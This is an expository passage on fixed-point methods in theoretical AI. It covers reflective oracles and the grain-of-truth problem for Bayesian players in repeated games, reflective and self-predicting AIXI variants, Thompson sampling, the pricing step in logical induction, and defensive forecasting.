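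In the strong form, ξᵢ is a weighted average over a countable class of environments, each with positive weight, and the class contains the true environment. If the true environment has weight w, its probability for any event is at most 1/w times the probability the player assigned. Both forms have trivial solutions. If each player's class contains only that player's strategy in some Nash equilibrium, every condition holds, but the players have nothing to learn.

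### Grim triggers and tit-for-tat

Kalai and Lehrer's less trivial example is the class of strategies already described for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, known as grim triggers. One of these strategies never defects first. Suppose each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

If a player is sure that the opponent follows one of these strategies but doesn't know which, the player's best reply is another grim trigger, whatever the prior. Once either side has defected, the opponent will defect forever, and the best reply is to do the same. Until then, both sides have always cooperated, so the player only has to choose a round t in which to defect first, or choose never to do so. Two such players end up either cooperating forever or, after some round, defecting forever.

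This argument fails if the class also contains tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat returns to cooperation after its opponent does. Suppose each round of delay halves the value of a reward. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating forever is worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6, and defecting forever is worth 5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 6. Alternating between defection and cooperation yields rewards of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth about 6.67 in total. A player who is nearly certain of facing tit-for-tat should therefore alternate, and alternating is neither a grim trigger nor tit-for-tat. Leike and colleagues describe this failure as typical.

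Adding the missing reply to the class does not solve the problem. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, adding the first player's best reply changes the second player's beliefs, and so may change the second player's best reply to one outside the class. Adding that reply changes the first player's beliefs in turn. They conclude that the class has to be a fixed point of this process, so that it already contains the optimal agents defined over it.

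### Two impossibility results

In 1997 and 2005 the economist John Nachbar published results that seemed to rule out any rich class of this kind. They concern repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the alternatives, and in which a player who must commit to an action first does worse than one who can answer the opponent's. Matching Pennies is such a game. The prisoner's dilemma is not, since defecting always pays more within a round, and this leaves room for the grim-trigger class. For the games it covers, the theorem, as Wyeth and colleagues present it, shows that no class of strategies can have all of these properties:

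- Each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- The class is closed under simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- For some fixed ε > 0, every randomising strategy in the class has a deterministic companion, also in the class, that only takes actions to which the randomising strategy gives probability above ε.
- Each player always has a reply in the class that comes within ε of the best possible.

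Some strategies that machines can carry out with a reflective oracle have no deterministic companion, however small ε is. The machines can be listed as T₁, T₂ and so on. One strategy queries the oracle in round t about whether T_t would play 1 with probability above 1/2, then plays 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any deterministic strategy in the class is some T_k, and it cannot be a companion to this strategy because the two are certain to play differently in round k.

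When the programs on the list can call a reflective oracle, the list includes even a strategy built to differ from everything on it, which would be impossible with ordinary programs. When this strategy reaches its own entry, it tries to do the opposite of what it does, like the liar machine, so the oracle has to answer with a fair coin flip.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young's 2001 result relies on small disturbances to the rewards. Suppose we add a random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each player's rewards in Matching Pennies. A rational player randomises only when heads and tails have exactly equal value. After the disturbance this has probability zero, so both players act deterministically. If they learned to predict each other, one of them could exploit the other's next move. Therefore either they fail to learn or they do not act rationally on their beliefs.

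The oracle construction avoids this result because its games must have rewards that a machine can generate. There are only countably many such games, and a continuous distribution gives any countable set probability zero, so the two theorems do not conflict. Wyeth and colleagues add that ties can arise in their setting because the players' beliefs include machines that never halt. The oracle completes these machines' probabilities, and it can do so in a way that makes the values of heads and tails exactly equal. The reply is sound, but Foster and Young's point still holds for players whose rewards vary continuously.

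### From reflective AIXI to a complete proof

No one found a rich class with a grain of truth until 22 years after Kalai and Lehrer's paper. The first paper on reflective oracles, in 2015, dealt only with single-round games. In the same year, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor extended the idea to agents that act and learn over time. Their reflective AIXI replaces the ordinary programs in AIXI's mixture with machines that can call a reflective oracle. The agent's hypotheses then include environments that contain another reflective AIXI.

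Two parts of this construction were incomplete. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor stated without proof that a machine with a reflective oracle can carry out the optimal policy, and Leike and colleagues proved this in 2016. The original method for sampling from the mixture also needed weights that an algorithm can compute to any desired accuracy. An algorithm can only approximate the simplicity weights of Solomonoff's theory from below, and the 2016 paper extended the result to these weights.

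Leike and colleagues presented their work as a full solution to the grain of truth problem. They wrote that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied immediately to known repeated games. In a 2025 paper, Wyeth and colleagues found this claim about known games deficient. Leike and colleagues had constructed a class of environments, but not the class of strategies that the theorem requires, and they had not proved that the theorem's conditions held. They had also claimed that every player must know that the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary. Leike and Taylor are authors of both papers, so they were partly correcting their own work.

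### Why the class contains its own best replies

The proof starts with a list of all the strategies in the class. No algorithm can produce such a list for ordinary computable strategies, because it would have to leave out the programs that sometimes loop and never choose an action. A reflective oracle completes every machine's output into proper probabilities, so each machine T₁, T₂, … yields a strategy, and every strategy in the class appears on the list.

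A player who doesn't know the opponent's strategy can now hold a belief over the whole list, which gives each strategy π a positive weight w_π. The aim is to find a strategy ζ in the class that, for every π, assigns any run of actions at least w_π times the probability π assigns it. The weighted average of all the strategies meets this bound. But to act on it, a machine needs the probability of the next action given the past, which is a ratio of two averages. With simplicity weights, the machine can approach both averages only from below, and an underestimate of the denominator makes the ratio too large.

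Wyeth and colleagues get around this with a machine Q that, by Kleene's recursion theorem, has access to its own source code. After a history h, Q chooses the action a with probability

$$\lambda_Q(a\mid h)=\sum_{\pi} w_\pi\,\frac{\pi(h)}{\zeta(h)}\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

Here π(h) is the probability that π gives to the actions in h, given the observations that came with them, and ζ is Q's own strategy after the oracle has completed it. Q finds ζ(h) by asking the oracle about itself on shorter histories. It never runs itself, so there is no endless loop. The probabilities λ_Q(a | h) may sum to less than 1, and the oracle then distributes the remainder, which can only raise them. Multiplying through by ζ(h) gives

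$$\zeta(ha)=\zeta(h)\,\zeta(a\mid h)\;\ge\;\sum_{\pi} w_\pi\,\pi(h)\,\pi(a\mid h)=\sum_{\pi} w_\pi\,\pi(ha)$$

The sum on the right is at least as large as each of its terms, so ζ has the desired property. The same inequality one step earlier guarantees that Q's probabilities sum to at most 1.

What remains is to show that the best reply to such a belief is also in the class. Rewards far in the future count for little, so a machine with the oracle can estimate the value of each action to any accuracy by planning far enough ahead. Estimates alone cannot settle a tie, which is part of what makes AIXI so hard to compute. The oracle offers a way round. For two actions α and β with values V(α) and V(β) between 0 and 1, construct a machine that outputs 1 with probability

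$$\tfrac12\bigl(V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1\bigr)$$

and ask the oracle whether this is above or below 1/2. If the values are 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, and the oracle's answer leads the agent to choose α. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer either way, but then both actions are optimal. The agent never has to find out that there was a tie. With more than two actions, it compares each in turn with the best so far.

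These steps use the Kakutani–Fan theorem only to show that the oracle exists. The rest of the argument uses the oracle's defining properties, Kleene's theorem and routine approximation.

The same tools also produce a Nash equilibrium directly. Each player is a program that computes a best reply to the other players' programs. Kleene's theorem lets the programs refer to one another, and the oracle answers all their queries consistently, so every program halts with a choice. Each player also responds optimally after moves that nobody makes in equilibrium. But these players know one another's programs from the start, so they don't need to learn how the others play.

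### Bayesian players in a known game

Kalai and Lehrer considered players who repeat the same game forever, each knowing their own payoffs and seeing everyone's moves. In Wyeth and colleagues' version, each player chooses an oracle-computable best reply to the belief that every opponent follows ζ. These replies are in the class, so everyone's beliefs contain a grain of truth and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. For every ε > 0, with probability one, there is a round after which the probabilities of future moves are, with high probability, close to those in an ε-Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than ε by deviating.

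In Matching Pennies, players who care mostly about the present round choose heads and tails with nearly equal probability. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best reply, and so never has a reason to randomise. Leike and colleagues note that these deterministic strategies are typically not computable even with the oracle. The best replies that are computable with the oracle consult it when two actions tie, and its answer may be random. The players' randomness thus comes from the oracle's freedom to randomise at equality, which the liar machine also needs.

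The theorem does not bound how long this takes or determine which equilibrium the players reach. Which equilibrium they reach matters in games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where permanent defection and, for patient players, lasting cooperation are both equilibria.

### Unknown games and Thompson sampling

Bayesian players can fail badly if they have to learn both the game and their opponents' strategies, even when their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example with Matching Pennies in which neither player knows the rules or that there is an opponent. The first player, who wins when the coins match, repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails. The second always plays heads, so the first player wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins the rest.

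Either player could win every round by changing strategy. But suppose each player's prior gives very high probability to an environment in which any departure from the present routine brings zero reward for ever. Winning a third of the time is better than that, so neither player ever tries anything else. Their predictions of what they see become accurate, but they never test their false beliefs about what would happen if they changed strategy. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for every game and every set of deterministic strategies, there are beliefs that make each strategy a best reply and that the players' experience never contradicts.

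A remedy is Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. The agent draws an environment at random, using its current beliefs as the probabilities, acts for a period as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. The length of the period depends on how much the agent discounts the future. If rewards lose half their value each round, three rounds cover seven eighths of all the value still to come. The agent gradually lengthens the periods so that they cover a growing share of that value. An agent with a dogmatic prior will occasionally draw an environment without the hell and follow the best policy for it long enough to learn something.

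Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, which means that in every environment of the class, the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best attainable shrinks to zero on average. Leike and colleagues derived their main result from this in a few lines. If all players use Thompson sampling over the oracle-computable environments, each player's environment, including its opponents, belongs to that class. The gap therefore shrinks to zero on average for each player, and the probability that the player is within ε of a best response approaches 1. The players don't need to know the game, or even that other players exist. Some reflective oracle is limit-computable, so strategies with this property are limit-computable too.

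The result has limitations. Thompson sampling requires weights that sum to 1, and simplicity weights generally do not. Wyeth and colleagues point out that with those weights, the agent might try to draw an environment and never succeed. The players also do not learn what would happen after moves that nobody makes, so the equilibrium they approach may rest on wrong beliefs about such moves. Finally, asymptotic optimality compares the agent only with what is still attainable. If the hell is real, an agent that explores its way into it loses everything but counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better there.

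### Learning rules that cover only part of the data

The oracle also improves on Solomonoff's theory when the task is pure prediction. Suppose every even-numbered bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. A good predictor should eventually predict the even bits correctly, but Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that Solomonoff's predictor M can fail to do so. They constructed a sequence whose odd bits depend on M's predictions, so that the probability M assigns to the correct even bit does not converge to 1.

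Kusum proved that ξ, the predictor built with a reflective oracle, always learns a rule of this kind. Her proof compares ξ with a hypothesis ν that follows the rule at even positions and copies ξ's predictions at odd ones. A machine with the oracle can compute ν, so ν is in the class and ξ gives it positive weight. This puts a fixed limit on how much the log-probability ν gives to the observed bits can exceed the log-probability ξ gives them. The two never differ at odd positions. If ξ gave the correct even bit a probability of 0.9 or less infinitely often, the difference would grow by at least 0.105 each time and eventually pass the limit. The same argument works for any threshold below 1, so the probability that ξ gives to the correct even bit must approach 1.

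This argument doesn't work for M, because M's predictions are too hard to compute for a hypothesis in its own class to copy them. But Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane found that even without an oracle, M does learn such rules if its probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Kusum proved that ξ, which uses the oracle, also learns rules that give only probabilities, for example that each even bit matches its predecessor 80 percent of the time. Whether the rescaled M learns these rules too is still an open question.

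### Agents that predict themselves

If the class contains the agent's own strategy, the agent can also make predictions about itself. In 2023 Elliot Catt, Hutter and others proposed Self-AIXI, which optimises only the next action. For everything after that, where AIXI would go on planning, it relies on a learned model of its own behaviour. In the notation used above, it picks

$$a_t\in\arg\max_{a}\,V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h\,a)$$

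where V is the reward to expect from taking a now and then acting as the self-model ζ predicts, in an environment drawn from the mixture ξ. Practical learning systems do something similar when they train a fast policy to imitate the results of a slow search.

Meulemans and colleagues explain why one-step planning with a self-model might match full planning. At first the agent looks one step ahead. As the self-model comes to predict this behaviour, its predictions already include one step of planning, so optimising the next action against them amounts to looking two steps ahead. Repeating this extends the horizon further.

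The 2023 paper assumed that Self-AIXI's strategy belongs to the class its self-model covers, but did not construct a class for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues proved that the oracle-computable strategies form such a class. The argument also needs a technical condition. Roughly, the self-model must not fall much further short of optimal play after an action the agent would not normally take than after one it would. Nobody has shown that this condition holds for any pair of classes, and Meulemans and colleagues report that it fails for Solomonoff mixtures. Their agents do not need the condition because they plan more steps ahead as time goes on.

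Meulemans and colleagues introduced these agents, the most developed successors to reflective AIXI, in November 2025. Each agent maintains one mixture over whole universes that contain the agent itself, so it predicts its own actions and can treat them as evidence about other agents. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent reasons that its copy will choose as it does, and it cooperates. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, since each agent could gain by defecting alone, and Meulemans and colleagues define new equilibrium concepts for it.

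Ordinary Bayesian agents can behave the same way because of a false belief. In another example, two players who care only about the present round each suspect that the environment copies their move. If they suspect this strongly enough, both cooperate, each sees the other's move match their own, and they cooperate for ever. Convergence to Nash equilibrium in Kalai and Lehrer's setting therefore depends on players treating their opponents' choices as independent of their own.

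Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach for agents that are part of their world. The agent's true environment is among its hypotheses, so there is no reason to treat its own actions as an adversary's, as happens in their negative result about joint AIXI. They also see a serious limitation in reflective AIXI's unlimited computing power, because it is unclear what such a model implies about an agent that improves its own reasoning. Both co-wrote the 2025 grain of truth paper, so they are assessing their own research programme.

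### One oracle for everyone

All the convergence theorems assume that the players consult the same oracle, because the class of strategies is defined relative to it. A player with a different oracle may follow a strategy that no machine with the other players' oracle can carry out. The other players then give that strategy no weight, and the theorems no longer apply.

The results of Wyeth and colleagues narrow this problem. Computable strategies are in the class whichever oracle defines it, so a player can still learn to predict an opponent who uses no oracle. The problem remains only for opponents whose behaviour depends on a different oracle. It disappears for a self-predicting agent in a computable environment, since it is natural for one agent to use one oracle for everything.

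The assumption is weaker than it might be because the players' priors can differ. Meulemans and colleagues also designed an alternative oracle that answers questions only about the predictions of one universal mixture. It avoids the arbitrary completion of machines that never halt, but all agents that use it must start from the same prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

Wyeth and colleagues argue that human players should assume others reason roughly as well as they do, and that any chain of "I think that you think" has to stop somewhere. They offer a reflective oracle as one model of how it stops. This explains why the chain ends, but not why it should end in the same place for everyone. Classical game theory has the same gap when it assumes that players know which equilibrium they are in. The oracle selects equilibria for all games at once, but the players still need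 some way to arrive at the same oracle.

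## How Brouwer's theorem sets prices in logical induction

A machine with a reflective oracle can find out what another program will output without running it. Without an oracle, a reasoner may have a program's complete source code and still not know the output, because running the program would take too long. Similarly, the definition of π settles whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7, but someone who hasn't done the calculation has to guess. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, addresses how to assign probabilities to such statements and improve them with further thought.

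Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about the digit. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is 7, then every true sentence implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

The usual defence of these rules is the Dutch book argument of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Someone whose probabilities break the rules will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker has to know the digit to profit from a wrong probability for it. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require only that the probabilities withstand bettors whose strategies a computer can generate quickly, and even those bettors may win a limited amount.

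### A market in mathematical sentences

A deductive process supplies proved sentences as a computable sequence of finite sets D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ ⋯. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. The list for day n gives every sentence a rational price between 0 and 1. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75 percent. A hypothetical market maker has to buy or sell any number of shares at the listed price.

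A trading strategy for day n assigns a formula to each of finitely many sentences. The formula gives the number of shares to buy as a function of all prices up to and including that day's, and a negative number means selling. It may combine prices and rational numbers using addition, multiplication, maximum, and 1/max(1, x), which never divides by zero. These operations are all continuous, so a small change in prices produces only a small change in the number of shares bought or sold. A trader is a sequence of strategies, one per day, and it is efficiently computable if some program outputs the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

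One simple trader compares φ with its double negation ¬¬φ. It subtracts the price of φ from the price of ¬¬φ, in dollars, then buys that many shares of φ and sells the same number of ¬¬φ. If φ costs 50 cents and ¬¬φ costs 60, it buys a tenth of a share of φ, sells a tenth of a share of ¬¬φ, and makes one cent regardless of what φ is about.

We don't yet know which sentences are true, so we value a trader's holdings in every possible world, meaning every assignment of true or false to all sentences. A world is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and respects the meaning of "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world may still contradict arithmetic if the deductive process has not yet exposed the contradiction. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, stays above some fixed level but has no upper limit.

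Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process produces the sentence on day t, the trader has lost 50 cents a day in some plausible worlds. From day t onwards, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. Its losses never exceed t/2 dollars, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that arithmetic neither proves nor disproves. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once the deductive process produces "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

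A market is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to the deductive process. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could exploit the market by repeatedly buying low and selling high, so every price converges. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. If a fast program lists theorems whose proofs get longer and longer, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the deductive process takes to prove it. Garrabrant and colleagues derive these properties from the criterion alone, and need a fixed-point theorem only to show that a computable market can meet it.

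### The Fixed Point Lemma

Prices are difficult to set because traders see them before ordering. The right prices for day n depend on the traders' orders, which in turn depend on those prices.

Take a single strategy T for day n, with all earlier prices already fixed. Let S′ be the finite set of sentences that T trades. If V is a list of prices for these sentences, let T(V)(φ) be the number of shares of φ that T buys at those prices. In a world W, a share of φ is worth W(φ), which is 1 or 0, so the day's trading gains

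$$\sum_{\varphi\in S'} T(V)(\varphi)\,\bigl(W(\varphi)-V(\varphi)\bigr)$$

According to the Fixed Point Lemma, there are prices V between 0 and 1 for which this sum is at most zero in every world W.

The proof adjusts the prices by the map

$$\text{fix}(V)(\varphi)=\max\bigl(0,\;\min(1,\;V(\varphi)+T(V)(\varphi))\bigr)$$

which raises the price of whatever T buys, lowers the price of whatever T sells, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that it is odd to add a number of shares to a price. Only the sign of the order matters at a fixed point, though, so doubling or halving every order inside the formula would leave the fixed points where they are.

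The possible price lists form the cube [0,1]^{S′}, which is nonempty, compact and convex and has one dimension for each sentence. The map fix sends the cube to itself because it cuts prices off at 0 and 1. It is continuous because T(V)(φ) is continuous in V, and adding V(φ) and cutting off the result preserve continuity. By Brouwer's theorem, there is a price list V with fix(V) = V.

Suppose that T buys some φ at these prices, so that T(V)(φ) is positive. If V(φ) were below 1, the map would raise it, and V would not be a fixed point. So V(φ) = 1. In the same way, if T sells φ, then V(φ) = 0. A share is always worth between zero and one dollar, so T cannot profit from either trade. Every term of the sum is therefore zero or negative in every world, which proves the lemma.

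The proof does not use logic. It covers even worlds in which φ and ¬φ are both true, and it treats "φ and ψ" as one more label with a price. Unlike the reflective oracle proof, it needs only finitely many dimensions, because each strategy involves only finitely many sentences. The prices of earlier days are already fixed, so the proof only has to make one day's prices consistent with one another at a time.

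### Markets with one or two sentences

When T trades only one sentence, V is a single price p. Here are the map and its fixed points for five strategies:

| Shares bought at price p | fix(p) | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − 2p | 1 − p | 1/2 |
| 1 at every price | 1 | 1 |
| −1 at every price | 0 | 0 |
| p − 1/2 | 2p − 1/2, cut off at 0 and 1 | 0, 1/2 and 1 |
| 1 if p is below 1/2, otherwise −1 | 1 below 1/2, otherwise 0 | none |

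The first trader values φ at 50 cents and places no order at that price. As with the liar machine, repeating the map would not find this fixed point, because the map sends 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.7 back to 0.3. The second trader buys at any price, so the price has to be $1, where the purchase can at best break even. The fourth trader buys more as the price rises. Its map has the same three fixed points as the machine that repeats a reflective oracle's answer about itself, and the lemma gives no reason to prefer one of them.

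Suppose a trader compares two sentences, φ and ¬¬φ, whose prices are x and y. It buys y − x shares of φ and x − y shares of ¬¬φ. The map swaps the two prices, sending (x, y) to (y, x). Its fixed points are the pairs with x = y, and any of them eliminates the trader's riskless profit.

If each order depended only on the price of its own sentence, one could set each price separately, as in the table, without needing Brouwer's theorem in more than one dimension. But *Logical Induction* lets the order for one sentence depend on the prices of all the others. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes this as allowing cross-elasticity of demand, which in economics means that demand for one good responds to the price of another. The traders that use this, like the one comparing φ with ¬¬φ, are the ones that force the market to respect logical relationships.

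### Why traders must be continuous

The last strategy in the table buys below 50 cents and sells from 50 cents up. Its map is the one from Matching Pennies, with a jump at 1/2 and no fixed point. No other map could prove the lemma for this trader, because the lemma's conclusion is false in this case. At any price below 50 cents, the trader buys and profits in worlds where φ is true. At any other price, it sells and profits in worlds where φ is false.

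The problem is worse when a sentence is about the market itself. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence χ that is true exactly if the market prices χ below 50 cents on day n. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true, and the trader has bought something worth a dollar for less than 50 cents. If the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false, and the trader has sold something worthless for at least 50 cents. Either way, the trader makes at least 50 cents. With a new sentence of this kind each day, it would exploit any market, as long as it limited how many unsettled bets it had at once. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that some condition like continuity is needed for a market to price sentences about itself accurately.

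A continuous trader can approximate the same strategy. It might buy a full share at 49 cents or less, sell a full share at 51 cents or more, and change its order steadily in between. Its order is zero at exactly 50 cents, which is the fixed point. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as limited precision, since however precisely a trader responds to prices, some shifts are too small to change its behaviour much.

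At exactly 50 cents χ is false, so the market gives even odds to a false sentence. The continuous trader doesn't profit from this, because it doesn't trade at that price. More generally, one can construct a sequence of sentences, each true exactly if its price on its own day is below 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's prices for these sentences converge to 80 cents. Traders would buy if the prices stayed detectably lower and sell if they stayed detectably higher. The prices end up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side they will fall on.

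The restriction makes other proofs longer. For example, the trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 has to phase its orders in and out, and the convergence proof has to account for the resulting fractional holdings.

*Logical Induction* also mentions ways to loosen the continuity restriction. Traders could give a set of acceptable orders at each price, which is how Kakutani's theorem handles the jump in Matching Pennies. Or the market could hide its prices and let traders draw random truth values for a sentence, with the price as the probability of "true". If a trader draws ten values, the probability that it places any given order is a polynomial in the price. Its average order is therefore continuous in the price, even if its rule for choosing an order from the draws is not.

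### Finding rational prices by search

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a suitable price list exists but doesn't construct one, and the prices may be irrational. For example, a trader that buys 1 − 2p² shares at price p stops trading only at p = 1/√2, about 0.7071. A market has to list rational prices, so the algorithm uses an approximation. On day n, it accepts any rational price list at which the strategy gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world.

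Such a list always exists. The strategy's gain in a world depends only on the truth values of the finitely many sentences it trades, so its largest gain over all worlds is the maximum of finitely many continuous functions of the prices. This maximum is at most zero at the fixed point, so by continuity it is below 2⁻ⁿ at all prices close enough to the fixed point, and some of those prices are rational.

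The algorithm finds one by brute force, testing finite lists of sentences and rational prices in turn until a list passes. For a strategy that trades k sentences, each test covers 2ᵏ combinations of truth values. The formulas give exact fractions when the prices are fractions, so there is no rounding error.

On day 3, a price is acceptable if the trader can gain at most 1/8 of a dollar. At a price of p = 0.6, the trader that buys 1 − 2p² shares buys 0.28 of a share and gains at most 0.28 × 0.4 = 0.112 dollars, so 0.6 is acceptable. On day 10, the limit is about a tenth of a cent. A price of 0.7 is no longer acceptable, because the trader could gain 0.6 cents, but 0.707 is.

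Brouwer's theorem is thus used only to prove that the search ends, and the program itself does not compute a fixed point. The limits 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to less than 1, so a trader that faces these prices every day never gains as much as a dollar in total, in any world.

### From one trader to all of them

The search protects the market against a single trader, known in advance, but the criterion covers every efficiently computable trader. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore combine all of these traders into one. They list all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, each program runs for at most the number of steps given by its polynomial at n, and it makes no trade if it has not produced a valid strategy by then. Every efficiently computable trader appears on this list.

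Simply adding up the traders' orders would not work. If one trader gains a dollar a day and another loses a dollar a day, their sum gains nothing, although the first exploits the market. Each trader therefore gets a budget. Let b be the budget in dollars, and let G(W) be what the trader has gained so far in a plausible world W (a negative number if it has lost). The algorithm multiplies the day's order T by

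$$\min_{W}\;\frac{1}{\max\!\left(1,\;\dfrac{-W(T)}{b+G(W)}\right)}$$

where −W(T) is what the order would lose in W. A trader with a budget of $5 that has lost $3 in some plausible world has $2 left there. If today's order could lose another $4 in that world, the algorithm halves it. A trader that would have overrun its budget makes this reduced trade and then none at all afterwards. Since b + G(W) is already fixed when the day begins, the factor varies continuously with the day's prices, and the reduced order is still a valid strategy. This step is also where the deductive process comes in, because only worlds consistent with the proofs so far count towards the budget.

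Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a successful trader needs, so the combined trader includes every trader at every whole-dollar budget. Trader k with budget b gets weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The sum is infinite, but only the first n traders are active on day n, and budgets above a certain size don't change their trades. An algorithm can therefore write the sum as one finite strategy.

Since no component loses more than its budget, the combined trader's losses are at most

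$$\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1}2^{-k-b}\,b=2$$

dollars. Now suppose the third trader on the list exploits the market and never falls as much as $5 behind. With a budget of $5 it trades freely, and its weight is 1/256. A 256th part of an unlimited gain is still unlimited, and the other components can take away at most $2. The combined trader would then exploit the market too. But the algorithm chooses each day's prices by a search against the combined trader, which therefore never gains a dollar. So no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and the market is a logical inductor.

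Nothing in this part of the proof needs a fixed-point theorem. It uses an enumeration of programs, some bookkeeping and a convergent sum.

### Defensive forecasting

The idea of choosing probabilities so that a known bettor cannot profit is older than logical induction. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) studies a betting game between two players, Skeptic and Forecaster, about a sequence of events. In each round, Skeptic announces a continuous function S(p), the number of tickets to buy at price p. Forecaster then names a probability p, the outcome y is revealed (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), and Skeptic gains S(p)(y − p). Forecaster can always prevent Skeptic's capital from growing. If S is zero somewhere, Forecaster picks a p where it is zero. If S is positive everywhere, Forecaster picks 1, and if S is negative everywhere, Forecaster picks 0.

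These are the prices that the table gives for a trader who trades only one sentence. With a single event, the intermediate value theorem is enough to prove that one of the three cases applies, and repeatedly halving the interval finds the forecast quickly. Vovk and colleagues tried this with ten halvings per forecast against a Skeptic that tests whether the forecasts match observed frequencies. On 1,000 random bits, the forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which essentially gives the share of ones so far. The next 1,000 bits were zeros, and the defensive forecasts adjusted to them fairly quickly. When 1,000 ones followed, the forecasts rose but slowed around 0.5.

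The paradoxical sentence χ has a counterpart in defensive forecasting. The statistician Philip Dawid pointed out that no forecasting method can match the observed frequencies on every sequence, because the next event might happen exactly when its forecast is below 0.5. On this sequence the defensive forecasts converge to 0.5, and no continuous test can detect a fault in them. A logical inductor treats χ the same way.

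With many events at once, the intermediate value theorem no longer suffices. Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, in *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, proved a general version in the same year. The outcomes y form a bounded set in ℝᵐ, or more generally a set with compact closure in a Hilbert space (a possibly infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles). Forecasts come from the smallest closed convex set F that contains the outcomes. For every continuous S there is a forecast f in F with

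$$\langle S(f),\,y-f\rangle\le 0\quad\text{for every outcome }y$$

where the angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of coordinates. If the outcomes are the corners of a cube, one for each combination of truth values, this is the Fixed Point Lemma. The proof is nearly the same as well. It sends f to the point of F nearest to f + S(f), and on a cube, finding the nearest point means cutting each coordinate off at 0 and 1. To allow for infinitely many dimensions, it cites the Schauder–Tikhonov theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to them.

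So the fixed-point step of logical induction was in print eleven years earlier, but without a way to compute the forecasts. Vovk and colleagues present their theorem as a pure existence result and call for efficient methods of finding the point. *Logical Induction* uses a brute-force search, which is not efficient. The 2016 work also added the merging of all efficient traders and dealt with outcomes that may never be revealed, whereas every round of the forecasting game ends with an answer.

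Vovk and colleagues give a reason to consider continuity a mild condition in their setting. By a principle of Brouwer's, distinct from his fixed-point theorem, every computable function of a real number is continuous, because a program has to answer after reading finitely many digits. This reason doesn't apply to logical inductors, because their prices are exact fractions. An ordinary program can tell without error whether a fraction is below 1/2, so the continuity requirement excludes strategies a computer could easily carry out.

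Other theorems can replace Brouwer's. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, traces the method to a 1976 result of Leonid Levin and reproduces Levin's proof. The possible forecasts form a simplex with one corner per outcome, and a forecast has the colour ω if the bettor gains nothing when ω occurs. The bets are fair, so the bettor's average gain under any forecast is at most zero. Every forecast therefore has the colour of at least one outcome to which it gives positive probability. By a 1929 theorem of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz, which is equivalent to Brouwer's, some forecast has all the colours, and against that forecast the bettor gains nothing whatever the outcome. *Predictions as statements and decisions* reaches a similar conclusion from a minimax theorem of Ky Fan.

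Vovk also handles discontinuous bettors by randomising the forecast very slightly. The proof makes the bettor's orders continuous by averaging them over nearby forecasts, applies the earlier theorem, and draws one of those nearby forecasts at random. For example, one bettor buys one ticket when the forecast is below 0.5 and sells one when it is 0.5 or higher. If the forecast is 0.499 or 0.5 with equal probability, the bettor gains y − 0.499 half the time and 0.5 − y the other half. The average gain is 0.0005, whatever y is.

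This works because the outcome in the randomised game is settled before the draw. The truth of χ, however, depends on the price the market actually announces. If the draw gives 0.499, χ is true and the trader has bought it. If the draw gives 0.5, χ is false and the trader has sold it. Either way the trader gains at least 50 cents, as much as it would without the randomisation.

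## Other constructions that rest on the same theorem

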